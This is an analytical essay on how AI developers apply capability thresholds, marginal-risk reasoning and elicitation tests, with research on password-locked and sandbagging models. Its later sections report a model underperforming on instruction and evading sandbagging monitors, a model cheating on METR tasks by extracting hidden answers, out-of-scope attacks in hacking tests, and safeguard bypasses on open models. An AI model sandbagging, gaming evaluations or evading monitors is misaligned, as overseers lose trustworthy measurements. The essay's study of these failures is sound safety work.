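
### When developers could not rule it out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, which it used for the first time. The earlier ASL-2 standard included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 required stronger defences, suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these defences, but its policy required ASL-3 for any model that it had not shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold.

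The evidence was largely a comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on key evaluations, and said it could therefore no longer rule out the need for ASL-3. It had already started preparing the ASL-3 protections because it expected that some model would soon need them.

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber as a precaution, for the same reason: it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Fortune (2026) quoted a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Anyone who read only his post would have thought OpenAI had found that the model reached the threshold.

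On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met the definition of Critical. At that point it had only a few days of internal results and some expert assessments, and it planned further tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations. By 1 September, it had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the definition.

These decisions support the critics on one central point. For Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, neither developer had established that its model was above the threshold, but neither was willing to release it as though it were below. Both decisions depended on how much doubt remained, which a verdict of "above" or "below" leaves out.

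In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had already promised such reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on the threshold finding alone.

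### Levels between the thresholds

Anthropic has since called the range in which tests don't cleanly separate safe models from dangerous ones a "zone of ambiguity". Claude Mythos 5 is an example. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that the model had reached the CB-1 threshold, for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not the CB-2 threshold, for help with novel ones. Anthropic introduced protections against both.

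Under the present thresholds, honest testers will tend to find a model below the threshold for a long time. They can't ethically go through the whole process of making a novel weapon, so they have to study the steps separately. To conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, they need evidence about nearly all the steps, but they can conclude that it hasn't because of one step that it can't do or that they couldn't test.

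One proposal is to keep the high thresholds and add warning levels between them, tied to particular bottlenecks. A developer might measure how much faster people complete a difficult laboratory step with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct the model's work. It would decide beforehand which results would trigger closer monitoring or restricted access. After a worrying partial result, the developer would have to add protection or explain why it wasn't doing so.

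Schuett and colleagues found support for several tiers of capability threshold, with an average agreement of 0.90. Even with more tiers, someone would have to judge how large a speed-up is too large, and a trigger set too low would burden many harmless models. The advantage is that a developer would make those choices before it had a finished model to sell.

### What the critics would use instead

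Many critics would require a safety case, in which the developer must argue that a release is safe rather than wait for a test to show that it is dangerous. Stelling and colleagues list three common kinds of argument: that the model lacks the dangerous capability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the capability, and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

Barnett and Thiergart are wary of safety cases, which often assume that a model that doesn't show an ability in tests can't use it to cause harm. Tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, so that assumption may not hold. They want developers to at least state and justify such assumptions. If a company has to write down that no foreseeable scaffold will greatly improve its model's hacking, outsiders can challenge that specific claim. OpenAI has moved some way towards this. Under its 2026 document, it records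 why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes could invalidate that reasoning.

Other critics want explicit limits on risk. Under the scheme Stelling and colleagues favour, a company first states the probability and severity of harm it will tolerate. It then pairs each measured level of capability with a measured level of protection, and uses a model of how harm could occur to show that the pair keeps risk within the limit. If the company can't achieve that level of protection, it stops.

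Collman and colleagues also want probabilities, including an allowance for dangers nobody has thought of. They cite NASA as an organisation that publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt. They accept that a figure may be only a guess. Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform decisions without determining them, which seems the better use of such numbers for now. Publishing a guess would still help, because outsiders could see which assumption made it low.

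Graduated safeguards would make the release decision depend less on a single threshold. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues supported setting two risk levels, one above which risk is unacceptable and one below which it needs no further reduction. Between the two, a company would keep adding protections unless their cost was grossly disproportionate to their benefit. Respondents also preferred that panels of governments, companies, researchers and other affected groups set the thresholds.

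The respondents still supported capability thresholds. They agreed fairly strongly (1.21) that thresholds should indicate when a model needs more safeguards, and less strongly (0.79) that they should help decide whether to deploy it. The survey may have encouraged some of this support, since it asked about kinds of threshold but not whether thresholds were a good idea.

### Where doubt should stop

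Defenders of thresholds can answer that "cannot rule out" applies to every model. If no test can set an upper limit on ability, a developer can't completely rule out danger even from a model far weaker than those already on sale. The AI Lab Watch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related point about OpenAI's "lower bound" sentence, arguing that although evaluations do give a lower bound, the purpose of these ones is to set an upper bound.

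A precautionary classification is also hard to reverse. If OpenAI can't rule out High capability for one model, it will struggle to do so for a more capable successor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* describes the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. These built on the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, which OpenAI had adopted without firm evidence of danger, and they extended such protections to users of a general chatbot. OpenAI has not published a test result that would remove a later model from this category.

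In practice, developers do judge some models to be below a threshold. Anthropic ruled out the next level, ASL-4, for Claude Opus 4 while remaining unsure about ASL-3. OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High in cyber, although it described the model as very capable, and treated its immediate successor as High. The companies can evidently distinguish a remote possibility from a realistic one, but they haven't published a general rule for doing so. This leaves considerable discretion to people with a conflict of interest.

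The most reasonable rule is to require a model to score below the threshold by a set margin. METR's draft rules for weaker models already work this way. A frontier developer could likewise announce in advance how much ability it assumes its tests have missed, and release a model as below High only if its scores were at least that far below the threshold. It would still need evidence that the margin was large enough.

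Collman and colleagues would probably not accept this for the most advanced systems. They think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with the field's current level of understanding. In their view, a developer that can't settle its doubts has a reason to stop building.

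## The case for judging a release by the risk it adds

Even a developer that knew exactly what its new model could do wouldn't know how much difference releasing it would make. If attackers can already get the same help from a model they downloaded last year, releasing another changes little, however capable it is. People who reason this way judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. By this test, whether a model scores above or below a capability threshold doesn't determine whether it is acceptable to release.

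### Where the idea comes from

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to open-weight models. Other researchers had warned that such models would help people make weapons, run scams and break into computers. Kapoor and colleagues objected that dangerous output alone is little evidence of added risk. For example, an open model could give accurate facts about pandemic pathogens that people could also find on the internet.

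They proposed a six-step assessment, adapted from computer security. The assessor first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place against it. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The assessor then considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties.

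Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They said that these six didn't by themselves show an added risk, not that the studies were wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They judged the added risk low when attackers use open models to find flaws in software, because attackers had long had automated tools for this, and defenders could run the same tools and fix the flaws first. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made these possible for years, but an open image model could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, after which people with no skill could use it, sometimes on a phone. Such images had already hurt people, and good defences were hard to find.

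The result for software flaws depended on three assumptions: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them to update their security practices, and the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. The assumptions about access and balance were easier to accept in early 2024 than they are now.

### The open-weights letter

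*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter from a group of companies, urged American policymakers in July 2026 not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. It had 25 signatories at launch (Lichtenberg, 2026) and more than 270 by 3 August. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia all signed.

The letter doesn't use the term "marginal risk", but parts of it use similar reasoning. It concedes that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers already use advanced AI, and that closed models can also be breached or misused. It asks for protections based on "real and demonstrated harms" rather than on an assumption that closed systems are safer.

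Hugging Face's response to the attack by OpenAI's agents gives some support to the point about defenders. The company used open-weight models to help investigate because the safeguards on advanced closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attempted exploit, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Anthropic didn't sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and wrote that the opposite seemed at least as likely.

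Most of the letter is about benefits, such as lower costs, more competition and customers' control over their own data. These belong in a release decision, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment provides no way to weigh them against the added risk. But the benefits don't show that the added risk is small, and the letter contains no estimate of that risk. Many of the signatories would also profit from wider use of open models.

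### Putting numbers on added risk

A simple formula shows what such an estimate would need:

Expected added harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success × (1 − share stopped by safeguards)

The difference in brackets is the uplift. An attempt counts as stopped if the safeguards deny the attacker useful help, even though the attacker can still go ahead without the model, at the old success rate.

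The table compares two models. All its numbers are invented, and every successful attack does the same amount of harm.

| | Below threshold, no safeguards | Above threshold, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Success rate without the model | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Success rate with the model | 0.12% | 0.50% |
| Extra successes before safeguards | 0.2 | 4 |
| Share stopped by safeguards | 0% | 97% |
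| Extra successes a year | 0.2 | 0.12 |

The more capable model gives an attacker 20 times as much uplift, yet releasing it adds less risk. Ranking models by capability can therefore produce a different order from ranking them by risk, and checking safeguards only above the threshold would miss the risk added by the less capable model.

The ranking is sensitive to how well the safeguards work, though. If they stopped 95% of attempts instead of 97%, the two models would add the same risk. At 90%, the capable model would add twice as much as the weaker one. If someone stole and published the capable model's weights, it would add four successful attacks a year.

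The number of attempts may also rise, because an easy-to-use model might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. If the weaker model raised attempts from 1,000 to 1,500, successes per year would rise from 1 to 1.8, an increase of 0.8 instead of 0.2. In cybersecurity, a release could also reduce harm, if defenders used the model to fix so many flaws that attackers succeeded less often than before.

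### What researchers can measure

Researchers study uplift with trials in which one group has a model and a control group does not. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a March 2026 trial in which novices used several frontier models for biosecurity knowledge tasks, while the control group had ordinary internet search. Researchers can use that design to measure what AI adds to internet search. To measure what one new release adds, they would have to give the control group the models already available.

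Small uplifts are also very hard to detect. A trial would need about 430,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 0.12% from one of 0.10%, by the usual statistical standard. Distinguishing 0.50% from 0.10% would take about 3,000 in each group. Nobody can run either trial on real attacks, so researchers measure performance on safer tasks and have to judge what it implies about the whole attack.

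Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose a more detailed calculation using Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. For phishing, they consider separately how AI affects the realism of messages, the choice of targets, the attackers' infrastructure and the volume of attacks, as well as countermeasures that use AI. Such a network can represent links that the simple formula leaves out, such as cheaper attacks leading to more attempts. It also shows how uncertain each input is. The inputs still come from tests, records of attacks and expert judgement, so the result may be inaccurate even if it is precise.

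Most current evaluations don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Developers who say a release adds little risk therefore often lack the measurements to support that claim.

### A less capable model with fewer safeguards

In 2026 SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 was a few months behind Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. But it refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set, whereas Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that the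 most capable models aren't necessarily the riskiest.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar weakness. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models in the comparison. GLM-5.2 appeared potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested, but that matters little to an attacker who runs the model on their own computer and can remove the safeguards. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes models altered to stop them refusing requests.

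Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude because Claude runs on systems the company oversees. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned the accounts and reported them. Z.ai can protect its own hosted service in the same way, but it can't monitor how people use downloaded copies of GLM-5.2.

These findings concern the share of attempts that safeguards stop, which is the last term of the formula. They make it plausible that GLM-5.2 added more risk than Opus 4.7, but they don't prove it. Proving it would also require knowing how much help attackers could already get from older open models, or from closed models whose safeguards they had learned to evade.

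### The choice of baseline

A marginal test depends heavily on its baseline. OpenAI's High threshold in biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays fixed as AI improves. Amazon's cyber threshold, which Jackson and colleagues quote, requires material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". As those tools get better, a model has to offer more to reach the threshold. Meta also uses a moving baseline for some cyber threats. It asks whether AI could do the job for significantly less than criminals charge on the black market.

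Suppose attackers succeeded 0.10% of the time with the tools of 2021 and succeed 0.45% of the time with today's models, and a new model would raise this to 0.50%. At 1,000 attempts a year, that is four more successful attacks than with the 2021 tools, but only half an attack more than with today's models. The second figure measures what this release would change, while the first also includes the danger that AI has already added since 2021.

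Today's models are the better baseline for judging a single release, provided the comparison includes only help that attackers can get. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* considers the added risk minimal if an open model only replicates abilities that are already "cheap and accessible elsewhere". It also recommends the most intensive testing for open models that outperform the best closed models. But those closed models may be available only to a few approved customers, or may refuse most attackers' requests, so an open model that only equals them could still give attackers help they couldn't get before.

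Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, call it the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish by itself. Five months after Anthropic announced it, they reported that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, also had strong abilities of this kind, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Most attackers had never had access to Mythos Preview, so comparing GLM-5.3 with it could understate the risk the release added. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor of Z.ai, concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious users could do, though they noted that it could help defenders too.

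### How small additions build up

If the baseline moves with each release, a series of acceptable releases can add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose ten companies each release a model that raises the yearly risk by 10% over its previous level, and everyone considers a 10% increase tolerable. Each company could truthfully say that it had added only 10%, but the risk after all ten releases would be about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10), because each release raises the baseline for the next.

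Measuring every release against the same fixed baseline would limit how much risk a series of small increases could add. If each release raised the risk by 10% and the limit were 50% above the starting level, the first four releases would pass, taking the risk to 1.46 times the original, and the fifth would fail at 1.61 times. But if a competitor released an equivalent of the fifth model anyway, a company that withheld its own would lose customers and the risk would still be about 1.6 times the original.

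Defenders of the marginal test can answer that society adapts between releases. The fifth step of the assessment by Kapoor and colleagues is to consider how defences will change in response to a new risk, including with the help of open models. If each release raised the risk by 10% and better defences then cut it by about 9%, the risk would stay roughly the same.

This answer is fairly strong for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But those flaws still have to be fixed, and many organisations are slow to install updates. The answer is much weaker for biology, because a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months to develop and longer to distribute.

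The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that a comparison made on release day can't establish how much harm will follow, because people may later fine-tune the model or find new ways to misuse it, so it proposes triggers for repeating the comparison. A developer could also use both baselines, comparing a release with today's tools to judge how much risk it adds and with a fixed year to check the total added risk. If the total had grown too large, withholding one more model might achieve little, but governments would have a reason to strengthen defences or restrict a whole class of releases.

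### When a competitor releases without safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already combines a fixed baseline with a moving one. For biology, the fixed baseline is 2021. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

A separate clause covers a competitor releasing a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Such a release could raise the baseline risk so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but it must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information showing that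 they are.

The clause is easy to defend with the formula. If any attacker can download a model that raises the success rate to 0.50%, strong safeguards on an equally capable closed model no longer prevent much harm but still burden legitimate users.

The conditions are weaker than they look, however. If a competitor had no safeguards, OpenAI could cut its own protections a long way and still be "more protective". The main limit is the requirement not to meaningfully raise overall risk, but OpenAI doesn't define "meaningfully". If several companies adopted the same clause, each could relax its protections in response to the others, and the small increases in risk could compound as in the ratchet. The duty to announce the change helps, because outsiders would at least know about it.

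GLM-5.3 seems to be the kind of release the clause describes, if it meets OpenAI's definition of High. OpenAI nevertheless limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and to GPT-6 Cyber. Both models were at Critical, and a less capable open model would not make their safeguards pointless.

### How far open models lag behind

The value of a safeguard on a closed model depends on how soon attackers can get an equally capable open one. The safeguards on the above-threshold model in the table prevent 3.88 successful attacks a year. If an open model of the same ability appears after five months, they will have prevented about 1.6. From then on, attackers can use the open model, so the closed model's safeguards prevent almost nothing.

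In recent measurements, the lag was a matter of months and varied with the task. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Its lag was therefore about two months shorter in cyber than overall.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in July 2026 that the gap was larger on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack, than on narrow cyber tasks. On one range, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as the eleventh step and then stalled. UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going. Either weakness would hinder an attacker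 who wants the model to do everything, but a skilled attacker could take over at the difficult step.

A developer can shorten the lag in one area by concentrating on it. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai considered the model so capable that it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls. It also gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Two weeks is a short time to repair widely used software, and Z.ai could not give defenders more time once it had published the weights.

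## Whether the tests find what a model can do

If the tests miss an ability, both the estimate of the risk a release adds and the comparison with a capability threshold can be wrong. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a capable user could later draw out of it. When that gap hides a dangerous ability, the developer reports a below-threshold result for a model that is above the threshold.

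Nobody knows how often this happens. To count the mistakes, a developer would need another way of knowing what each model can do, which would make the tests unnecessary. But a developer can work out how the chance of a mistake depends on the quality of the tests and on how likely the model was to be dangerous in the first place.

### How much doubt a "below" result leaves

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company tests 1,000 models and 200 of them are actually over the threshold. Its tests catch 80% of the 200 and miss the other 40. They also wrongly flag 10% of the 800 models below the threshold, which leaves 720 correctly rated as below. So 40 of the 760 below-threshold results are wrong, and a model with such a result still has about a 5% chance of being over the threshold.

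Suppose the testers use a poor scaffold and catch only half of the dangerous models. They miss 100 instead of 40, and the chance that a "below" result is wrong rises to 100 in 820, or about 12%. The company would see a few more models pass, but it couldn't tell from the scores that its tests had gotten worse.

The result also depends on how many models were over the threshold to begin with:

| Share of models over the threshold | Chance that "below" is wrong if tests catch 80% | Chance that "below" is wrong if tests catch 50% |
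|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 5 | 5% | 12% |
| 1 in 2 | 18% | 36% |

Low scores on even mediocre tests leave little doubt that a small model far behind the frontier lacks a dangerous capability, because it was unlikely to have it in the first place. If a model's predecessor scored just below the threshold, the chance that the new model has the capability might be closer to one in two before testing, so low scores on the same tests give much weaker assurance. Developers therefore have good reason to demand more evidence as their models approach a threshold, even if the tests haven't changed.

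Running a second set of tests helps if the two sets make different mistakes. If the second set also caught 80% of dangerous models, independently of the first, only 8 of the 200 would pass both, and the chance that a model passing both was dangerous would fall to about 1%. But if both sets used the same poor scaffold, they could easily miss the same 40 models, and adding more tests with that weakness may help little.

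### Where the tests go wrong

Weak elicitation is the most familiar source of error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says testers should aim to find the score a model could reach if it were improved as much as a motivated attacker would improve it. As an example of how much elicitation can add, it cites the Naptime scaffold's gain on CyberSecEval 2. The paper also notes that testers can always find another way to improve a model's performance, so they have no obvious place to stop, and it leaves open how much effort is appropriate. A developer can still defend a stopping point by referring to a particular attacker.

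Good elicitation doesn't help if testers choose the wrong proxy task. OpenAI's biology tests include questions, but also check whether a model can work directly with tools, such as by ordering precursor materials online. Barnett and Thiergart warn that proxies may be too narrow, and that a less restricted setting may allow approaches the testers never tried. Testers also can't design a proxy for an attack that nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might find biological threats that people have missed.

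Proxies can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR measures AI agents on software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and agents did worse on messier tasks. So a developer can't correct for proxies by adding a few points to every score.

The number of tasks matters too. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts that a model will succeed half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. For the longest tasks, the curve depends on very little data. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that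 only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

If a model failed all five tasks, it might still be able to do up to about 45% of similar tasks, at 95% confidence. With 31 failures out of 31, the upper limit would fall to about 9%. These figures assume that the tasks are a random sample of the work in question, which overstates how representative they are. Repeating the same tasks adds limited information. METR runs each task six times, but when it tested GPT-5 on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third of them and always failed at another third. More runs on those tasks would mostly have confirmed those results.

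A test can also become too easy. A low score is some evidence that a model lacks the ability, but once a model passes nearly every item, the score no longer shows how much more it could do. If the hardest item is easier than the dangerous task, even a perfect score doesn't show whether the model is above or below the threshold, so the developer can no longer use the test to rule out the danger.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This made its estimates for recent models significantly more precise. By May it had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The larger suite had been able to measure the most capable models reliably for only about three months.

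### Eleven hours or 270

The measurement became even less stable in June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, to a version without guardrails, and to the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model properly, and Sol cheated on many of the tasks METR did have.

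METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would decide its score. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

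METR's estimate depends on how it scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Sol scores below Mythos Preview under the usual rule, but far above it if cheating counts as success. The upper end of the middle interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

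None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure would understate Sol's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success would credit the model with software skills it may not have, although finding an exploit shows some hacking ability. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

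METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly better at software and research than the best existing models, and that Sol didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. To reach that threshold, a model would have to automate AI research fully, either as a superhuman research scientist or by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, rated Sol below even the lower threshold in this category, High. Having a model at that level would be roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

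METR's conclusion about Critical is believable, but METR based it on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the time horizon. This approach works while a model is far from the threshold and progress is steady. The trend would be a poor guide if a model had made a sudden jump, which is when a developer most needs a direct measurement.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, because METR had seen confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. But it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information.

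### Experiments with hidden abilities

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, but the greater risk with a below-threshold result is that the model can do a task and doesn't do it when tested. Researchers know of only a few natural examples of this, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created artificial ones in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*.

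A password-locked model gives good answers if its prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. Researchers can use the password to measure how much ability they have hidden, then try to recover that ability without the password, as an outside tester would have to. They can compare what they recover with what they hid, whereas ordinary capability tests have no known answer to check against.

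Greenblatt and colleagues used a password to lock the abilities of models with about seven billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. Without the password, the models imitated Pythia models that were much weaker at these tasks. The researchers then tried two broad ways of unlocking the locked abilities.

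The first method was to fine-tune the locked model on examples of good answers. For tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because one letter contains much less information than a full solution. Examples from one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. When the task was to explain coding mistakes, however, fine-tuning never brought the model up to its performance with the password.

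The quality of the examples mattered greatly. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, surpassed Llama-7B but often stayed far below their true ability, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened a conclusion Anthropic had drawn about Claude 3, because Anthropic had tried to bring out that model's dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude.

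The second way was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. In one version, the researchers collected 640 answers, trained the model on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating one so bad at mathematics that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. When the researchers locked a model to produce random text, reinforcement learning failed because there were no correct answers to reward.

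These findings suggest that testers can recover a hidden ability if they have good examples of it, or if the model sometimes succeeds and they can recognise success. Experts can write examples of help with known weapons. Barnett and Thiergart argue that training on examples fails for abilities beyond those of any human, such as finding a kind of security flaw that nobody has discovered, because no examples exist. Testers could try reinforcement learning instead, since they can check whether an exploit works even if no person could have written it. But reinforcement learning needs some early successes, and a model that hides the ability well might not produce any.

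A fair objection is that the locks were too easy to open. Greenblatt and colleagues had added them by fine-tuning, so it is not very surprising that more fine-tuning removed them. To check this, they trained tiny models from the start with the lock in place. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, but still only a small number. They also acknowledge that a real model's hidden abilities might depend on context in much more complicated ways than whether a password is present.

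Later researchers have taken the objection seriously. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes password-locked models as easy to unlock, both with prompts and with further training. If almost any method can recover the hidden knowledge, a tester who succeeds learns that the lock is weak but very little about how strong the method is. The paper therefore builds test models in stages, one of which makes them more resistant to clever prompts and another more resistant to training. The models must also retain the hidden knowledge, because otherwise a tester who recovered nothing couldn't tell whether the method had failed or there was nothing left to find.

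*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also uses a lock called circuit breaking. An ordinary password lock trains the model to answer differently when the password is missing. Circuit breaking also trains the model's internal representations to differ, on the assumption that this makes the ability harder to recover. To find the parts of the network responsible, the researchers compare the model's internal activity when it underperforms with its activity when it answers honestly. A tester without the password has no honest answers to use, so they write the beginning of the model's response for it. This needs no training or worked examples, and on its own recovers part of the hidden ability.

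So the early results probably make elicitation look easier than it would be with a model that hid an ability well. They are still good evidence about the most common kind of failure, where nobody is hiding anything and the testers used a poor prompt.

### Models that know they are in a test

A password-locked model underperforms because researchers trained it to. It would be more worrying if a commercial model sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) in its own safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this when instructed to, and that it evaded monitors designed to catch sandbagging.

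OpenAI told Astra to underperform, so the finding shows what Astra can do, not that it tends to underperform or that it held back in its capability tests. In cyber, at least, Astra got the highest possible rating, so sandbagging can't have produced a false "below". A later model with the same skill could get a false "below" that way, and developers would have lost one of their main ways of checking for it.

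That check is the chain of thought. Testers can't easily distinguish a deliberate mistake from an honest one by watching only what a model does, but its written reasoning may show which it was. Astra's reasoning was less revealing than that of earlier models. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could lead it to write disproportionately less. Astra could also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide its real reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that for now it can evade monitors mainly on tasks simple enough to do without written reasoning.

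Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined Astra for OpenAI and found that it expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 51%. Astra behaved well in some of these tests. In one, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days, and it concluded that because Astra expressed awareness so often, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

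Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges with internet access that seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. It often considered that the whole environment might be simulated, sometimes correctly. If it attacked only when it had correctly judged the targets to be fake, the tests would be weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. UK AISI couldn't determine whether it had, and noted that models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

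Both of these evaluations tested how Astra behaves. A test of ability is somewhat less vulnerable to a model recognising it, because the model may still do its best. Recognition would put a model falsely below the threshold only if the model then held back, and nobody has shown that this has happened with a released model.

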